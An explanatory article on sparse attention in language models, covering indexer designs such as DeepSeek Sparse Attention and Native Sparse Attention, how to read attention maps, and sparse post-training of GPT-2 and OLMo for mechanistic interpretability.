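# Reverse-engineering learned attention patterns in sparse attention models

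## What sparse attention is and what an attention map shows

Large language models process text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most of these models are transformers, neural networks that pass information between tokens through an operation called attention. In ordinary or "dense" attention, each token takes in information from every token before it, in proportions that depend on the text. In sparse attention, it takes in information from only a few of them. Developers adopted sparse attention mainly to save computation, because the number of token pairs grows with the square of the text's length. Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Native Sparse Attention* that attention accounts for 70 to 80 percent of the total delay when a dense model generates text after 64,000 earlier tokens.

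Sparse attention also matters to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's outputs from its internal workings. Training determines which earlier tokens a model attends to, and the resulting patterns can contain regularities that nobody designed. Reverse-engineering such a regularity means finding it, explaining what computation produces it, and testing whether the model's behaviour depends on it. This work starts from the attention map, a table that is easy to misread, especially in sparse models, where an empty cell can have several different causes.

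### A map of six tokens

Consider the sentence "The cup fell because it slipped", with each word as one token. At an attention layer the network holds a vector (a list of numbers) for each of the six positions, and it multiplies that vector by three learned matrices to obtain a query, a key and a value. The query belongs to the token that reads. The key belongs to a token it can read from, and the value is the content that moves if it does. For each pair, the dot product of query and key gives a score, which is high when the two vectors point in similar directions. Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, write the whole operation as follows (with the index for the head left out):

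$$o_t=\sum_{i\le t}\alpha_{t,i}\,v_i,\qquad \alpha_{t,i}=\frac{\exp(q_t\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j\le t}\exp(q_t\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}$$

Here $q_t$ is the query at position $t$, $k_i$ and $v_i$ are the key and value at position $i$, and $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The fraction on the right is the softmax function, which turns any list of scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The condition $i\le t$ is the causal mask. It lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens, because a model trained to predict the next token must not have access to it.

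Suppose the token "fell" has a score of 0 for "The", 1.0 for "cup" and 0.6 for itself. The exponentials of these scores are 1, 2.72 and 1.82, which add up to 5.54. Dividing each by this total gives weights of about 0.18, 0.49 and 0.33, which form the third row of the map below. The other rows are also made up for illustration.

| Reading token (query) | The | cup | fell | because | it | slipped |
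|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1.00 | – | – | – | – | – |
| cup | 0.60 | 0.40 | – | – | – | – |
| fell | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.33 | – | – | – |
| because | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.20 | – | – |
| it | 0.15 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.10 | – |
| slipped | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

A row shows where one token gets its information. The row for "it" has most of its weight on "cup", which is consistent with this part of the network linking a pronoun to its noun, though one row of one sentence is very thin evidence. A column shows how heavily the other tokens draw on one token. Column totals need more care because, unlike row totals, they are not fixed at 1. The column for "The" adds up to 2.43 and the column for "cup" to 1.91, but 1.00 of the larger total comes from the first row, in which "The" can attend only to itself. More tokens can attend to early tokens than to late ones, so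 a raw column total favours early tokens whatever the model has learned. Each cell on or below the diagonal is an edge, a query-key pair through which information can move. The dashes mark pairs that the causal mask rules out.

A transformer computes many such maps for a single input. Each layer contains several heads, attention units that work in parallel with their own query matrices, and each head has its own map. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the smaller of two models that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2026, has 43 layers with 64 query heads each, or 2,752 heads in total. Each layer after the first takes the previous layer's output as its input, so its vector at "cup" already includes information that earlier layers moved there. In these later layers, the column labeled "cup" therefore stands for a position in the text and only loosely for the word.

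### Four sources of zeros

The exponential function never reaches zero, so every edge that the causal mask permits in a dense softmax map has positive weight, even if a plot rounds it to zero. An exact zero on or below the diagonal must come from another mechanism.

The oldest mechanism is a fixed mask, in which the designers decide before training which tokens can attend to which others. In OpenAI's Sparse Transformer (2019), some heads read a run of recent tokens and others read tokens at regular intervals further back. Longformer (2020) combines a window of nearby tokens with a few global tokens that are connected to every other token. Training doesn't change which cells a fixed mask sets to zero, so those zeros carry no information about what the model learned.

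An indexer is a small learned component that makes the zeros depend on the text. It scores the earlier tokens, or blocks of them, and passes only the highest-scoring ones to the main attention, which applies softmax to that subset. Tokens outside the subset have a weight of exactly zero. The designers set the number of tokens selected, called the selection budget, so a query with only one useful earlier token still gets the full budget. If the input is shorter than the budget, there is no sparsity, so a model with a budget of 2,048 tokens would treat the sentence about the cup as a dense model does. Studying selection in such a model therefore requires inputs longer than the budget.

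A third possibility is to replace softmax with a function that can itself return zero. Sparsemax, which André Martins and Ramón Astudillo introduced in 2016, subtracts a threshold $\tau$ from every score and cuts off whatever is negative:

$$p_i=\max(z_i-\tau,\,0),\qquad \text{with } \tau \text{ such that } \sum_i p_i=1$$

For the scores 1.0, 0.6 and 0, the threshold is 0.3, which gives weights of 0.7, 0.3 and 0. The number of zeros depends on the gaps between scores. If all three scores are halved, sparsemax returns about 0.57, 0.37 and 0.07, with no zeros. Entmax is a family of functions with a parameter that runs from softmax (at 1) to sparsemax (at 2) and beyond. At the common setting of 1.5, it gives all three tokens in the original example nonzero weights, though the last gets only 0.07.

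The table compares these results with two ways an indexer with a budget of two tokens might change the row for "fell".

| Treatment of the row for "fell" | cup (score 1.0) | fell (score 0.6) | The (score 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Indexer keeps "cup" and "fell", then softmax | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Indexer keeps "cup" and "The", then softmax | 0.73 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Entmax at 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
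| Sparsemax | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |

The third line of the table is correct because an indexer ranks tokens by its own scores, which may not agree with those of the main attention. With sparsemax, a zero means that the head's own score for a token was low relative to the others, but an indexer produces a zero for any token it ranks too low, whatever the head's own score.

The remaining source of zeros is a learned on-off gate on an edge or a head. Training can close the gate permanently or make it close only for particular inputs. These gates appear mostly in models that researchers retrain to interpret them, and the next section explains that training.

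### How three indexers select tokens

DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-V3.2*, introduced DeepSeek Sparse Attention, usually shortened to DSA. For a query token $t$ and an earlier token $s$, its indexer computes

$$I_{t,s}=\sum_{j=1}^{H} w_{t,j}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(q_{t,j}\cdot k_s)$$

The sum runs over the $H$ heads of the indexer, which are separate from the heads of the main attention and have their own queries and keys. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a mismatch in one indexer head does not cancel a match in another. For example, if one head outputs 2 with a weight $w$ of 0.5 and another outputs −3 with a weight of 1, the score is 0.5·2 + 1·0 = 1. The indexer computes this score for all the earlier tokens and keeps the 2,048 with the highest values. The main attention then runs softmax over those tokens alone. All the heads of a layer use the same 2,048 tokens because they share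 one stored compressed vector per token, which is efficient on a graphics processor.

DeepSeek-AI made this model by adding the indexer to a finished dense model in two stages. In the first stage, it kept the attention dense and froze everything except the indexer. It summed the attention weights of all heads for each query and trained the indexer to reproduce the resulting distribution. It measured the error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. This stage took 1,000 steps and 2.1 billion tokens. In the second stage, which took 944 billion tokens, DeepSeek-AI turned on selection and the whole model adapted to it. The indexer kept learning to imitate the main attention, but only over the tokens it had selected, while the rest of the model learned from predicting text as usual. The indexer never receives a signal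 about whether its selection helped the prediction. Later sections cover the side effects of training it only to imitate attention.

*A Preliminary Study on the Promises and Challenges of Native Top-k Sparse Attention* (2025) compares, layer by layer, the tokens the indexer selects in an experimental version of DeepSeek-V3.2 with the highest-scoring tokens in each head of the main attention. It concludes that the indexer's selection, which all heads share, approximates exact selection. This conclusion is about averages over heads and inputs, so an individual head with an unusual attention pattern could still lose tokens it would otherwise attend to.

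MiniMax Sparse Attention selects blocks of tokens and builds on grouped-query attention, in which a group of query heads shares one set of keys and values. Each group has its own index query, and all groups share one index key per token. The indexer scores every visible token by scaled dot product, gives each block of 128 tokens the score of its highest-scoring token, and keeps 16 blocks per group, always including the block that contains the query. The group's heads then apply softmax to all the visible tokens in those blocks, at most 2,048 of them. As in DSA, the indexer learns to imitate the main attention, here averaged over the heads of its group, and its training signal does not reach the rest of the model. Lai and colleagues trained a model with 109 billion parameters this way on 3 trillion tokens and found that it performed about as well as a dense counterpart on standard benchmarks.

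A block's score is that of its highest-scoring token, so selecting a block also selects up to 127 other tokens, however the indexer scored them. The compulsory block guarantees that the last token in a block can read the 127 tokens before it, but guarantees the first token only itself. This design produces a sawtooth along the diagonal in a plot of what each query can read.

Native Sparse Attention, the design of Yuan and colleagues, has no separate indexer. Each query reads through three branches with their own keys and values:

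- The compressed branch summarises overlapping stretches of 32 tokens, one starting every 16 tokens, as single entries, and the query attends to all of them.
- The selected branch reuses the attention weights from the compressed branch as importance scores for blocks of 64 tokens, adds them up over the heads in a group, and keeps 16 blocks at full resolution. The very first block and two local blocks are always among them, which leaves 13 to be won on merit.
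- The sliding-window branch covers the most recent 512 tokens.

The model multiplies each branch's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 computed from the current token, and adds the three results. Unlike the on-off switches described above, these gates can take any value in that range. A token's attention weight is hard to state as one number because a nearby token can contribute through all three branches, each with a different gate and value vector.

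Because the importance scores come from attention that the model already uses, ordinary text prediction trains them and the design needs no imitation target. Yuan and colleagues tried an imitation loss on a model with 3 billion parameters and got worse predictions. Their experiment used blocks, so it does not show whether an imitation loss would also hurt DSA, which selects single tokens and starts from a trained dense model.

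| | DeepSeek Sparse Attention (V3.2) | MiniMax Sparse Attention | Native Sparse Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of selection | single token | block of 128 tokens | block of 64 tokens |
| Budget per query | 2,048 tokens | 16 blocks (2,048 tokens) | 16 blocks (1,024 tokens), besides the window and the summaries |
| Heads that share a selection | all heads in the layer | one group of heads | one group of heads |
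| Always included | nothing | the query's own block | the first block and two local blocks |
| Training signal for selection | imitation of the main attention | imitation of the main attention | prediction of text |

### Which current models have these designs

DSA has spread beyond the model it came from. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, adopted it in GLM-5, according to Sebastian Raschka, who publishes comparisons of model architectures. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ADIndex*, used GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 as examples of DSA in production. GLM-5.2 keeps the mechanism but lets nearby layers reuse a selection, which Raschka describes as a four-layer pattern. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. In GLM-5.3-Flash, only 11 layers use DSA, and the other 34 use linear attention, according to Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes*.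 Linear attention keeps a running summary of the text instead of individual tokens to read from, so it offers no map of this kind. MiniMax has released a model with its own design, MiniMax-M3.

*DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes models that alternate between two kinds of attention layer through most of the network. In one kind, the model merges the text into one entry for every 4 tokens, and a DSA indexer then picks 512 entries in V4-Flash or 1,024 in the larger V4-Pro. In the other kind, the model merges 128 tokens into each entry and attends to all the entries. Both kinds also attend to a window of the last 128 tokens, unmerged. V4-Flash has 21 layers with an indexer and 20 that read the heavily merged text, by the count in *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026). Its first two layers have only the window.

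This works well for speed, but it makes the maps harder to read because most columns no longer correspond to individual tokens. Each entry in the selecting layers draws on 8 tokens, because neighbouring entries overlap, and mixes them in different proportions for each component of the vector. There is therefore no unique way to divide the weight on an entry among its tokens. DeepSeek-V3.2 is older and slower, but it selects individual tokens, so it looks like the better subject for interpretability.

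V4 also departs from the standard formula by adding a learned constant for each head to the softmax denominator, so the weights in a row can sum to less than 1, or even to nearly 0. If that constant were $e^2$, about 7.39, the row for "fell" would become 0.08, 0.21 and 0.14, and 57 percent of the attention would go to no token. A plot that rescales every row to its own maximum would hide this shortfall.

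The budgets in these models are also set for speed, and they leave far too many edges for a person to understand one by one, which is the reason for retraining models specifically to be readable. With an input of 131,072 tokens, a dense head has about 8.6 billion edges. A DSA layer with a budget of 2,048 reduces that by a factor of about 32, but still leaves some 266 million to each of its heads.

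### The selection map and the weight map

A model with an indexer produces two maps, while a dense model produces one. For each query, the selection map has a 1 for every key the query was allowed to read and a 0 for every other key. The weight map has the weights that the main attention gave to the selected keys. Keys that were not selected always have a weight of 0, but a selected key does not necessarily have a large weight. If a query selects 2,048 tokens, their weights sum to 1 and average about 0.0005, and many of those tokens will contribute next to nothing.

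Selection maps and weight maps also differ in number. DeepSeek-V3.2 has one selection map per layer and one weight map per head, so it is wrong to say that a particular head in this model selects certain tokens. In MiniMax-M3, the same claim could be true of a group of heads.

Selection maps from neighbouring layers closely resemble one another. Bai, Dong and colleagues (2026) found in *IndexCache* that adjacent layers of a DSA model with 30 billion parameters shared 70 to 100 percent of their selected tokens. *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) tested how much the remaining differences matter in DeepSeek-V3.2 by keeping indexers in only some layers and copying their selections to the others. With an indexer in one layer of every eight, scores on three long-context benchmarks stayed within the margin of error. With one in 32, the score on LongBench v2, a hard reading test, fell by about 30 points,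 though additional training of the remaining indexers reduced the loss to about 5. So a pattern that appears in the selection maps of ten successive layers amounts to fewer than ten independent findings, and may be much closer to three in GLM-5.2, where nearby layers reuse the same selection.

Neighbouring queries also select many of the same tokens. Qi and colleagues took groups of 16 consecutive tokens from texts of about 128,000 tokens and counted how many different tokens the 16 queries in each group selected. Without any overlap the count would be 32,768. The largest count for any group ranged from 4,486 to 22,688, depending on the layer. Layers evidently differ greatly in how much their selection depends on the individual query, and a statistical test that treats each row as an independent observation will overstate the evidence most in the layers with the highest overlap.

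Scoring every earlier token takes a lot of computation. Qi and colleagues found that the indexer took 54 percent of processor time while DeepSeek's model read in a text of 128,000 tokens. Several recent methods speed this up by scoring only some of the tokens. *AttentionIndex* (2026) defines the quality of such a method as its recall, the fraction of the exact selection that it recovers. A selection map recorded with one of these methods may therefore omit tokens that the trained indexer would have selected. Recording the exact selection, with every earlier token scored, avoids this problem.

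### Ablation, patching, circuits and position

Neither map alone shows how a head affects the model's output. Finding that out takes an intervention such as ablation, which removes a component, or replaces its output with a neutral value, and measures what changes. In *Optimizing Native Sparse Attention with Latent Attention and Local Global Alternating Strategies*, Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) ablated the branches of Native Sparse Attention in models with 340 million parameters. The intact model always found a pass-key in a text of 2,000 tokens. When they removed the selected branch after training, the success rate fell to 23.6 percent, and a model trained without that branch reached 27.6 percent. Together, these results are good evidence that retrieval in this design depends on the selected branch.

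Removing the window branch from the trained model brought retrieval to zero, but it also left the model unable to predict text at all. A model trained without the window from the start found the pass-key every time. On a harder version of the task, with a long random identifier in place of the pass-key, that model scored 99.4 percent, against 79.2 percent for the full design. Removing a part from a trained model therefore shows that the model depends on it, without showing that the task requires it.

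Activation patching is a more selective intervention that replaces a component's output on one input with its output on another and measures the effect on the answer. For the example above, one could run a model on "The cup fell because" and on "The boy fell because", copy one head's output from the first run into the second, and see whether "it" becomes a more likely next word than "he". A circuit is a small set of components that together produce a behaviour like this, for instance the heads and other parts that carry information from "cup" to the point where the model predicts the pronoun.

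Rotary position encoding, or RoPE, rotates each query and key by angles proportional to its position in the text. The dot product of two rotated vectors depends on the difference between their angles, so the score reflects the distance between the tokens as well as their content. DeepSeek-V4 applies RoPE to only 64 of the 512 components of each query and key and leaves the other 448 unrotated, so their contribution to the score depends on content alone. One head can therefore combine a pattern at a fixed distance with a pattern tied to meaning.

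### When a pattern counts as novel

Most regularities in attention maps are either built in or already known, so a search for new ones needs a standard for what counts as a discovery. A pattern can reasonably count as one if neither the mask nor the rest of the architecture forces it, no established description covers it, and it predicts something about the model's behaviour that can be tested on inputs not used to find it.

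Many patterns in sparse models are built into the design, so they are not evidence of learning. Examples include the heavy use of the first block in Native Sparse Attention, the sawtooth along the diagonal in MiniMax-M3, and identical selections across layers that share an indexer. Strong attention to the first token or the previous token is already familiar, as are several other patterns that later sections describe, so these do not count as new findings. The hardest requirement to meet is that the description of a pattern predict something about the model's output. With thousands of heads and millions of edges, some maps will look orderly by chance, and a description that fits the maps but implies nothing about the output cannot be distinguished from such a coincidence.

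A case from Hu and colleagues shows how the conditions apply. When they trained a model without the window branch, some of its selected attention came to concentrate on nearby tokens, as window attention does, although nobody had designed it to. The finding has predictive content because it explains why that model did about as well on common-sense questions as the full design (43.75 percent on average against 43.80). It is less clear whether the pattern was unforced, because Native Sparse Attention in its original form always includes two local blocks, and one would have to separate those from the blocks selected by score. The finding fails the novelty condition in any case, because attention to nearby tokens is among the best-known patterns.

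## Retraining a model so that its attention is sparse enough to read

One way to look for attention patterns is to study a model that its developers made sparse for speed, such as DeepSeek-V3.2 or GLM-5. People use these models, so a pattern found in one is a fact about a working system. But their selection budgets leave far too many edges to read.

The other option is to take a finished dense model and train it further until few edges remain. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, did this to GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, and to OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. After retraining, the average head in OLMo uses about one edge per token. But retraining also changes the model, and the main argument about the method is over how much the retrained model differs from the original.

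### The gate, the penalty and the constraint

Penalising the weights of an ordinary softmax layer would not make it sparse. Many weights would shrink, but a weight of 0.001 still lets information through. Draye and colleagues therefore put an on-off gate on every edge. For query $i$ and key $j$, the gate is

$$A_{ij}\sim\mathrm{Bern}\big(\sigma(q_i\cdot k_j)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

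Bern($p$) stands for the Bernoulli distribution, a coin toss that gives 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The layer then multiplies each attention weight by its gate:

$$\mathrm{SparseAttn}(Q,K,V)=\Big[A\odot\mathrm{softmax}\Big(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\Big)\Big]V$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and $\odot$ multiplies two tables cell by cell. The gate reuses the head's query and key, so the dense model's weights load unchanged.

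The row for "fell" in the sentence about the cup can serve as an example, with new numbers. GPT-2's queries and keys have 64 components, so softmax uses the dot product divided by 8, while the gate uses the dot product itself. If the dot products are 8 for "cup", 4.8 for "fell" and −5 for "The", the gates open with probabilities of 0.9997, 0.992 and 0.007. Softmax alone would give weights of about 0.54, 0.36 and 0.11. With the gate for "The" shut, the row becomes 0.54, 0.36 and 0, and the weights are not rescaled to sum to 1. If all three dot products were strongly negative, all the weights would most likely be 0 and the head would attend to nothing at that position, which is impossible with softmax alone.

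The shut token still counts in the softmax denominator, so its key slightly affects the weights of the other tokens. An empty cell in one of these maps therefore means that no content moves along that edge, but it doesn't rule out all influence.

A coin toss has no gradient, so during training a smooth random function stands in for it (the "Gumbel-softmax trick"). The quantity to minimise is the expected number of open edges in a layer, which is the sum of the gate probabilities:

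$$\mathbb{E}[|A|]=\sum_{i,j}\sigma(q_i\cdot k_j)$$

For the example row this comes to about 2.0. The remaining problem is how hard to press. A penalty that is too weak leaves a tangle, and one that is too strong can shut every edge. Draye and colleagues avoid picking a strength by setting a limit on the damage instead:

$$\min_\theta \sum_l \mathbb{E}[|A_l|]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{CE}\le\tau$$

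CE is the cross-entropy loss, the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the actual next token, so lower is better. The target $\tau$ is a number close to the dense model's loss, $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, and $l$ runs over the layers. In practice they solve

$$\max_{\lambda>0}\,\min_\theta\Big[\sum_l \mathbb{E}[|A_l|]+\lambda\,(\mathrm{CE}-\tau)\Big]$$

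by alternating small steps on $\theta$ and on the multiplier $\lambda$. While the loss is below the target, $\lambda$ falls and the edge count gains relative weight. When the loss rises above the target, $\lambda$ grows and prediction comes first again. OLMo's loss jumped at around 100,000 steps, for example, and the pressure on the edges eased by itself until the model had recovered. Draye and colleagues also found it helpful to add a distillation term, which penalises differences between the predictions of the sparse model and those of the dense one.

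### How few edges remain

| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of inputs | 64 tokens | 512 tokens |
| Loss before retraining | 3.48 | 2.24 |
| Loss after retraining | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Open edges | 0.22% | 0.44% |
| Edges per head that the causal mask permits | 2,080 | 131,328 |
| Open edges per head | about 4.6 | about 578 |
| Open edges per query | about 0.07 | about 1.1 |
| Training time on one H100 processor | 7 days | 14 days |

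The last three edge counts are calculated from the percentages, which are assumed to be shares of the $n(n+1)/2$ causal edges per head on an input of $n$ tokens. On average, a GPT-2 head has no open edges at more than nine in ten positions. All 144 heads together have about 660 open edges on a 64-token input, few enough for a patient person to go through. OLMo has 1,024 heads and keeps roughly 590,000 edges on a 512-token input, which is too many to go through one at a time.

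Retraining makes the model slightly worse at prediction. The target loss for OLMo was 0.05 above the dense model's, and a difference of that size means that the model gives the correct next token about 5 percent less probability in the geometric mean. The sparse OLMo stayed close to the original on a range of benchmarks. A university group has enough compute to do the retraining, helped in OLMo's case by LoRA, a technique that trains compact corrections to the weights instead of the full weights. The retraining does not make the model faster, because the gates require the dot product of every query with every key.

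These counts also show why a fixed top-$k$ selection, the mechanism behind the indexers of the previous section, would not work here. Even the smallest possible $k$, 1, would give each GPT-2 head 64 edges per input, about 14 times as many as the gates left open. In OLMo, a $k$ of 1 would give nearly the same total as the gates, but every head would have to read exactly one token at every position, even when no token was useful to it. Draye and colleagues argue more generally that a good $k$ is hard to choose, that a low one can harm the model, and that top-$k$ selection cannot give different heads different numbers of edges depending on the text.

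### From an addition model to copying

The clearest attention maps come from a toy task. Draye and colleagues trained two small transformers, each with four layers and one head per layer, to add two-digit numbers. One was an ordinary dense model and the other had the gates. Both learned to add correctly. In the dense model, attention spread over nearly all the positions, and its maps show no recognizable procedure.

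In the sparse model, each digit of the answer attends in the first layer to the two input digits in its column. For 47 + 38, the units digit of the answer would attend to 7 and 8, and the tens digit to 4 and 3. In the second layer, a digit attends to the carry only when there is one, so those edges are inactive for a sum such as 42 + 31, which has no carry. This is the method children learn at school, and it is visible in the plot without further analysis.

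This example supports only limited conclusions. The addition model was trained to be sparse from the start, with a penalty of fixed strength, so it is not a case of post-training and there is no earlier dense model to compare it with. Its task also has a short solution that people already know. The example shows what a readable map can look like under these conditions.

A copying task gives a fairer idea of how the method works on a real language model. Draye and colleagues ran GPT-2 on pairs of prompts, one that leads to the correct token and one altered to lead to a different token. They scored each head by patching in its output from the altered prompt, ranked the heads by this score, and kept the fewest top-ranked heads that preserved 90 percent of the model's preference for the correct token. The dense model needed 61 heads and the sparse model needed 9. The 9 look like textbook induction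 heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token after it. In their attention maps, each token attends to a single earlier token at a fixed distance.

They repeated the procedure on tasks that earlier circuit research had made standard:

- In indirect object identification, the model reads a sentence such as "Then, Mary and John went to the park. Mary gave a ball to" and should continue with "John". OLMo got a longer version of this task.
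- In the greater-than task, GPT-2 completes "The demonstrations lasted from the year 1363 to 13" and should choose a number above 63.
- In the docstring task, OLMo fills in the name of an argument in the description of a piece of code.

Across models and tasks, the sparse circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges.

The figures for heads are more informative than those for edges. Retraining had already shut more than 99 percent of the model's edges, and a circuit can't contain more open edges than the model has, so some reduction was certain. The number of edges in the circuits fell by a factor of at most 97, while the total number of edges on ordinary text fell by a factor of about 230 in OLMo and 450 in GPT-2. This difference would be expected if most of the edges that disappeared had never mattered much to these tasks.

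Circuit size also depends on the baseline, the value that replaces a component's output when it is switched off. This can be zero or the component's average output, and for each model Draye and colleagues reported whichever gave the smaller circuit. They used the same rule for dense and sparse models, so it does not obviously favour either, but it means that absolute numbers, such as 9 heads, are the more favourable of two results.

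### The opposite of "large"

Heads and edges show where information moves but not what the information is. To connect the two, Draye and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders. A transcoder is a separate network trained to imitate a model's feed-forward layers (the layers between the attention layers) using a few active "features", many of which respond to a recognisable topic. In an attribution graph, the nodes are features and the links are estimates of how strongly one feature drives another. Attention heads carry these effects from one token to another, and in a dense model dozens of heads can contribute to a single link.

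For the prompt *The opposite of "large" is "*, the sparse GPT-2 should continue with "small". After pruning, its graph has 82 features, most of them in four groups: features for opposition, for size, for words in quotation marks, and for the output "small". The size features at the word "large" connect directly to the output. Five heads, which all read from "large" and write to the last token, account for 80 percent of that connection. In the dense GPT-2, the same connection is spread over more than forty heads.

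The five heads attend to "large" because features for opposition and size at that position feed their keys, while features for quotation feed their queries at the last token. The heads therefore fetch a size word that the context has marked for reversal, and their output turns "large" into "small". Across ten such graphs, the sparse model needed 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs than the dense one to account for 90 percent of a link. Computing each graph took minutes instead of hours because a shut edge needs no calculation.

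*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests transcoders on a small logical model whose workings are known in advance, and finds that they can rewrite a computation with several successive steps as a sum of one-step computations. The finding that five heads work in parallel, in one step from "large" to "small", has the same form, so it may be an artifact of the transcoder. The shut edges do not depend on the transcoder, so the claim that few heads connect the two positions is better supported than the claim about what those heads carry.

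### Whether it is still the same model

Retraining took 1.2 million steps for GPT-2 and 400,000 for OLMo. That is long enough for a model to change how it works, so a circuit in the retrained model may have no counterpart in the original. The constraint on the loss does not prevent this, because it fixes the average quality of the predictions and not how the model computes them. The distillation term pulls the predictions towards those of the dense model, but two models can compute the same prediction in different ways.

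Draye and colleagues measured the change in GPT-2 by ranking the heads of the dense and sparse models by importance on two tasks, indirect object identification and greater-than. The top heads of the two models overlapped by 40 to 50 percent. Two random sets of 20 heads out of 144 would overlap by about 14 percent, so the models share more important heads than chance would predict. Still, at least half of the sparse model's top heads were not among the dense model's.

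The agreement is much weaker for edges. The open edges of each sparse head were compared with the same number of strongest edges from the corresponding dense head. Over 300 passages of text, 5 to 10 percent coincided, compared with 2 to 5 percent for randomly matched heads.

The comparison of edges may exaggerate the difference. Dense GPT-2 puts much of its attention on the first token, and retraining removes most of this beyond the early layers. The sparse model was therefore bound to lose many of a dense head's strongest edges. An edge may also have moved to another head, which a head-by-head comparison would miss. Even so, given these numbers, the sparse map can't be treated as a cleaned-up copy of the dense map.

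Draye and colleagues do not see the difference between the retrained model and the original as a problem, because they say they never set out to preserve the dense circuit. In their view, dense models spread a behaviour over too many parts for anyone to follow, and retraining is meant to gather it into fewer. This is a good answer if the aim is to build a readable model and then use it, because its circuits are then the ones that matter. It does little to help an investigator whose question was about the original GPT-2.

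Retraining still shows that a model starting from GPT-2's weights can reach nearly the same loss with 0.22 percent of the edges. Draye and colleagues take this to suggest that much of attention's computation is redundant, which is true in the sense that a retrained model can do without it. Whether the dense model relies on the removed edges is a separate question, as it was for the window branch of Native Sparse Attention, and only an experiment on the dense model can answer it.

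The sparse circuit helps in planning that experiment because it narrows the candidates from 144 heads to nine. If the overlap on the other tasks is a guide, around four of those nine should matter for copying in the dense model too. Repeating the retraining with other random seeds would also help. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey co-written by Draye, recommends this kind of check for findings about mechanisms in general. If several runs from the same dense model produced the same nine heads, something in the original weights would presumably be responsible, but if the heads differed from run to run, the circuit would depend a good deal on chance.

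### Where the method comes from

The gate and the self-adjusting multiplier come from *SPARTAN* (Lei, Schölkopf and Posner, 2024), which presents a transformer that predicts how objects in a scene will move. Each token is an object, and the simulator's rules determine which objects influence which, so researchers can compare the learned edges with a correct answer, which nobody has for ordinary text.

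Lei and colleagues counted the edges that differed between the learned graph and the true one. In a version of the video game Pong, the average was 1.51 for the sparse model and 6.37 for a dense transformer. In a simulation with balls, cannons and ladders, the averages were 1.17 and 6.29. The dense model's graph included every attention weight above a threshold, which they chose to best match the true graph. This favored the dense model, since the true graph would not be available in practice. The sparse model also predicted slightly better than the dense one in both environments.

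This is better evidence that the gates find real dependencies than anything in the language experiments. However, these are dependencies among the objects in the data, and the models were sparse throughout training, so the result doesn't support the idea that a retrained model keeps the mechanisms of the original dense model.

One part of the original design did not carry over. In a network with several layers, "fell" can read "cup" in one layer, and "it" can read "fell" in the next, so that information gets from "cup" to "it" without a direct edge. Lei and colleagues therefore penalised the number of paths through the whole network, which they obtained by multiplying the layers together:

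$$\bar A=(A^{L}+I)\cdots(A^{2}+I)(A^{1}+I)$$

$A^l$ is the table of gates in layer $l$, and the identity matrix $I$ represents each token's access to its own earlier state. The entry of $\bar A$ for "it" and "cup" is the number of routes between them. The penalty used for language models adds up edges layer by layer and does not count these routes. Even if every head in a post-trained model has an empty cell for a pair of tokens, information may pass between them through a third token.

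### Sparse weights instead of sparse attention

OpenAI researchers have tried making the parameters sparse instead of the attention. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models on Python code while forcing most of the parameters to zero, leaving about 1 in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest. An "edge" in their circuits is a nonzero parameter connecting two parts of the network, not a link between two tokens. At equal loss, the sparse models' circuits for 20 simple coding tasks were about 16 times smaller than those of dense models. The circuit that closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark has only nine edges. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) adds that a substantial share of the nonzero parameters can be explained individually, a far larger share than in dense models.

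A model with sparse weights can still have dense attention maps. Gao and colleagues describe a circuit that determines whether a nested list closes with one bracket or two. One of its heads attends almost equally to all tokens so far, which averages a signal for opening brackets over them. This mechanism is easy to explain, but a penalty on attention edges would penalize the head as heavily as possible, because an average over 512 tokens needs 512 edges. Sparse post-training presumably steers models away from averaging and towards reading single tokens, so the scarcity of averaging heads in a post-trained model is weak evidence about how many the original model had.

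If the model averages, as this circuit suggests, a very long list should dilute the signal and cause mistakes. Long lists did cause mistakes, both in the sparse model and in dense models of similar ability. A mechanism found in a sparse model can therefore lead to a correct prediction about a dense one, even though the two share no weights.

Gao and colleagues also tried to link a sparse model to a particular dense one. Starting from a trained dense model, they trained a sparse model together with "bridges", learned maps that translate the internal state of either model into that of the other at every layer. They then altered the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model, which became much more likely to output the other mark. The effect was weaker on a second task. They call these results preliminary, but the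 approach addresses the question that sparse post-training leaves open. However, weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times the computation of dense models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect the method to scale to the largest models.

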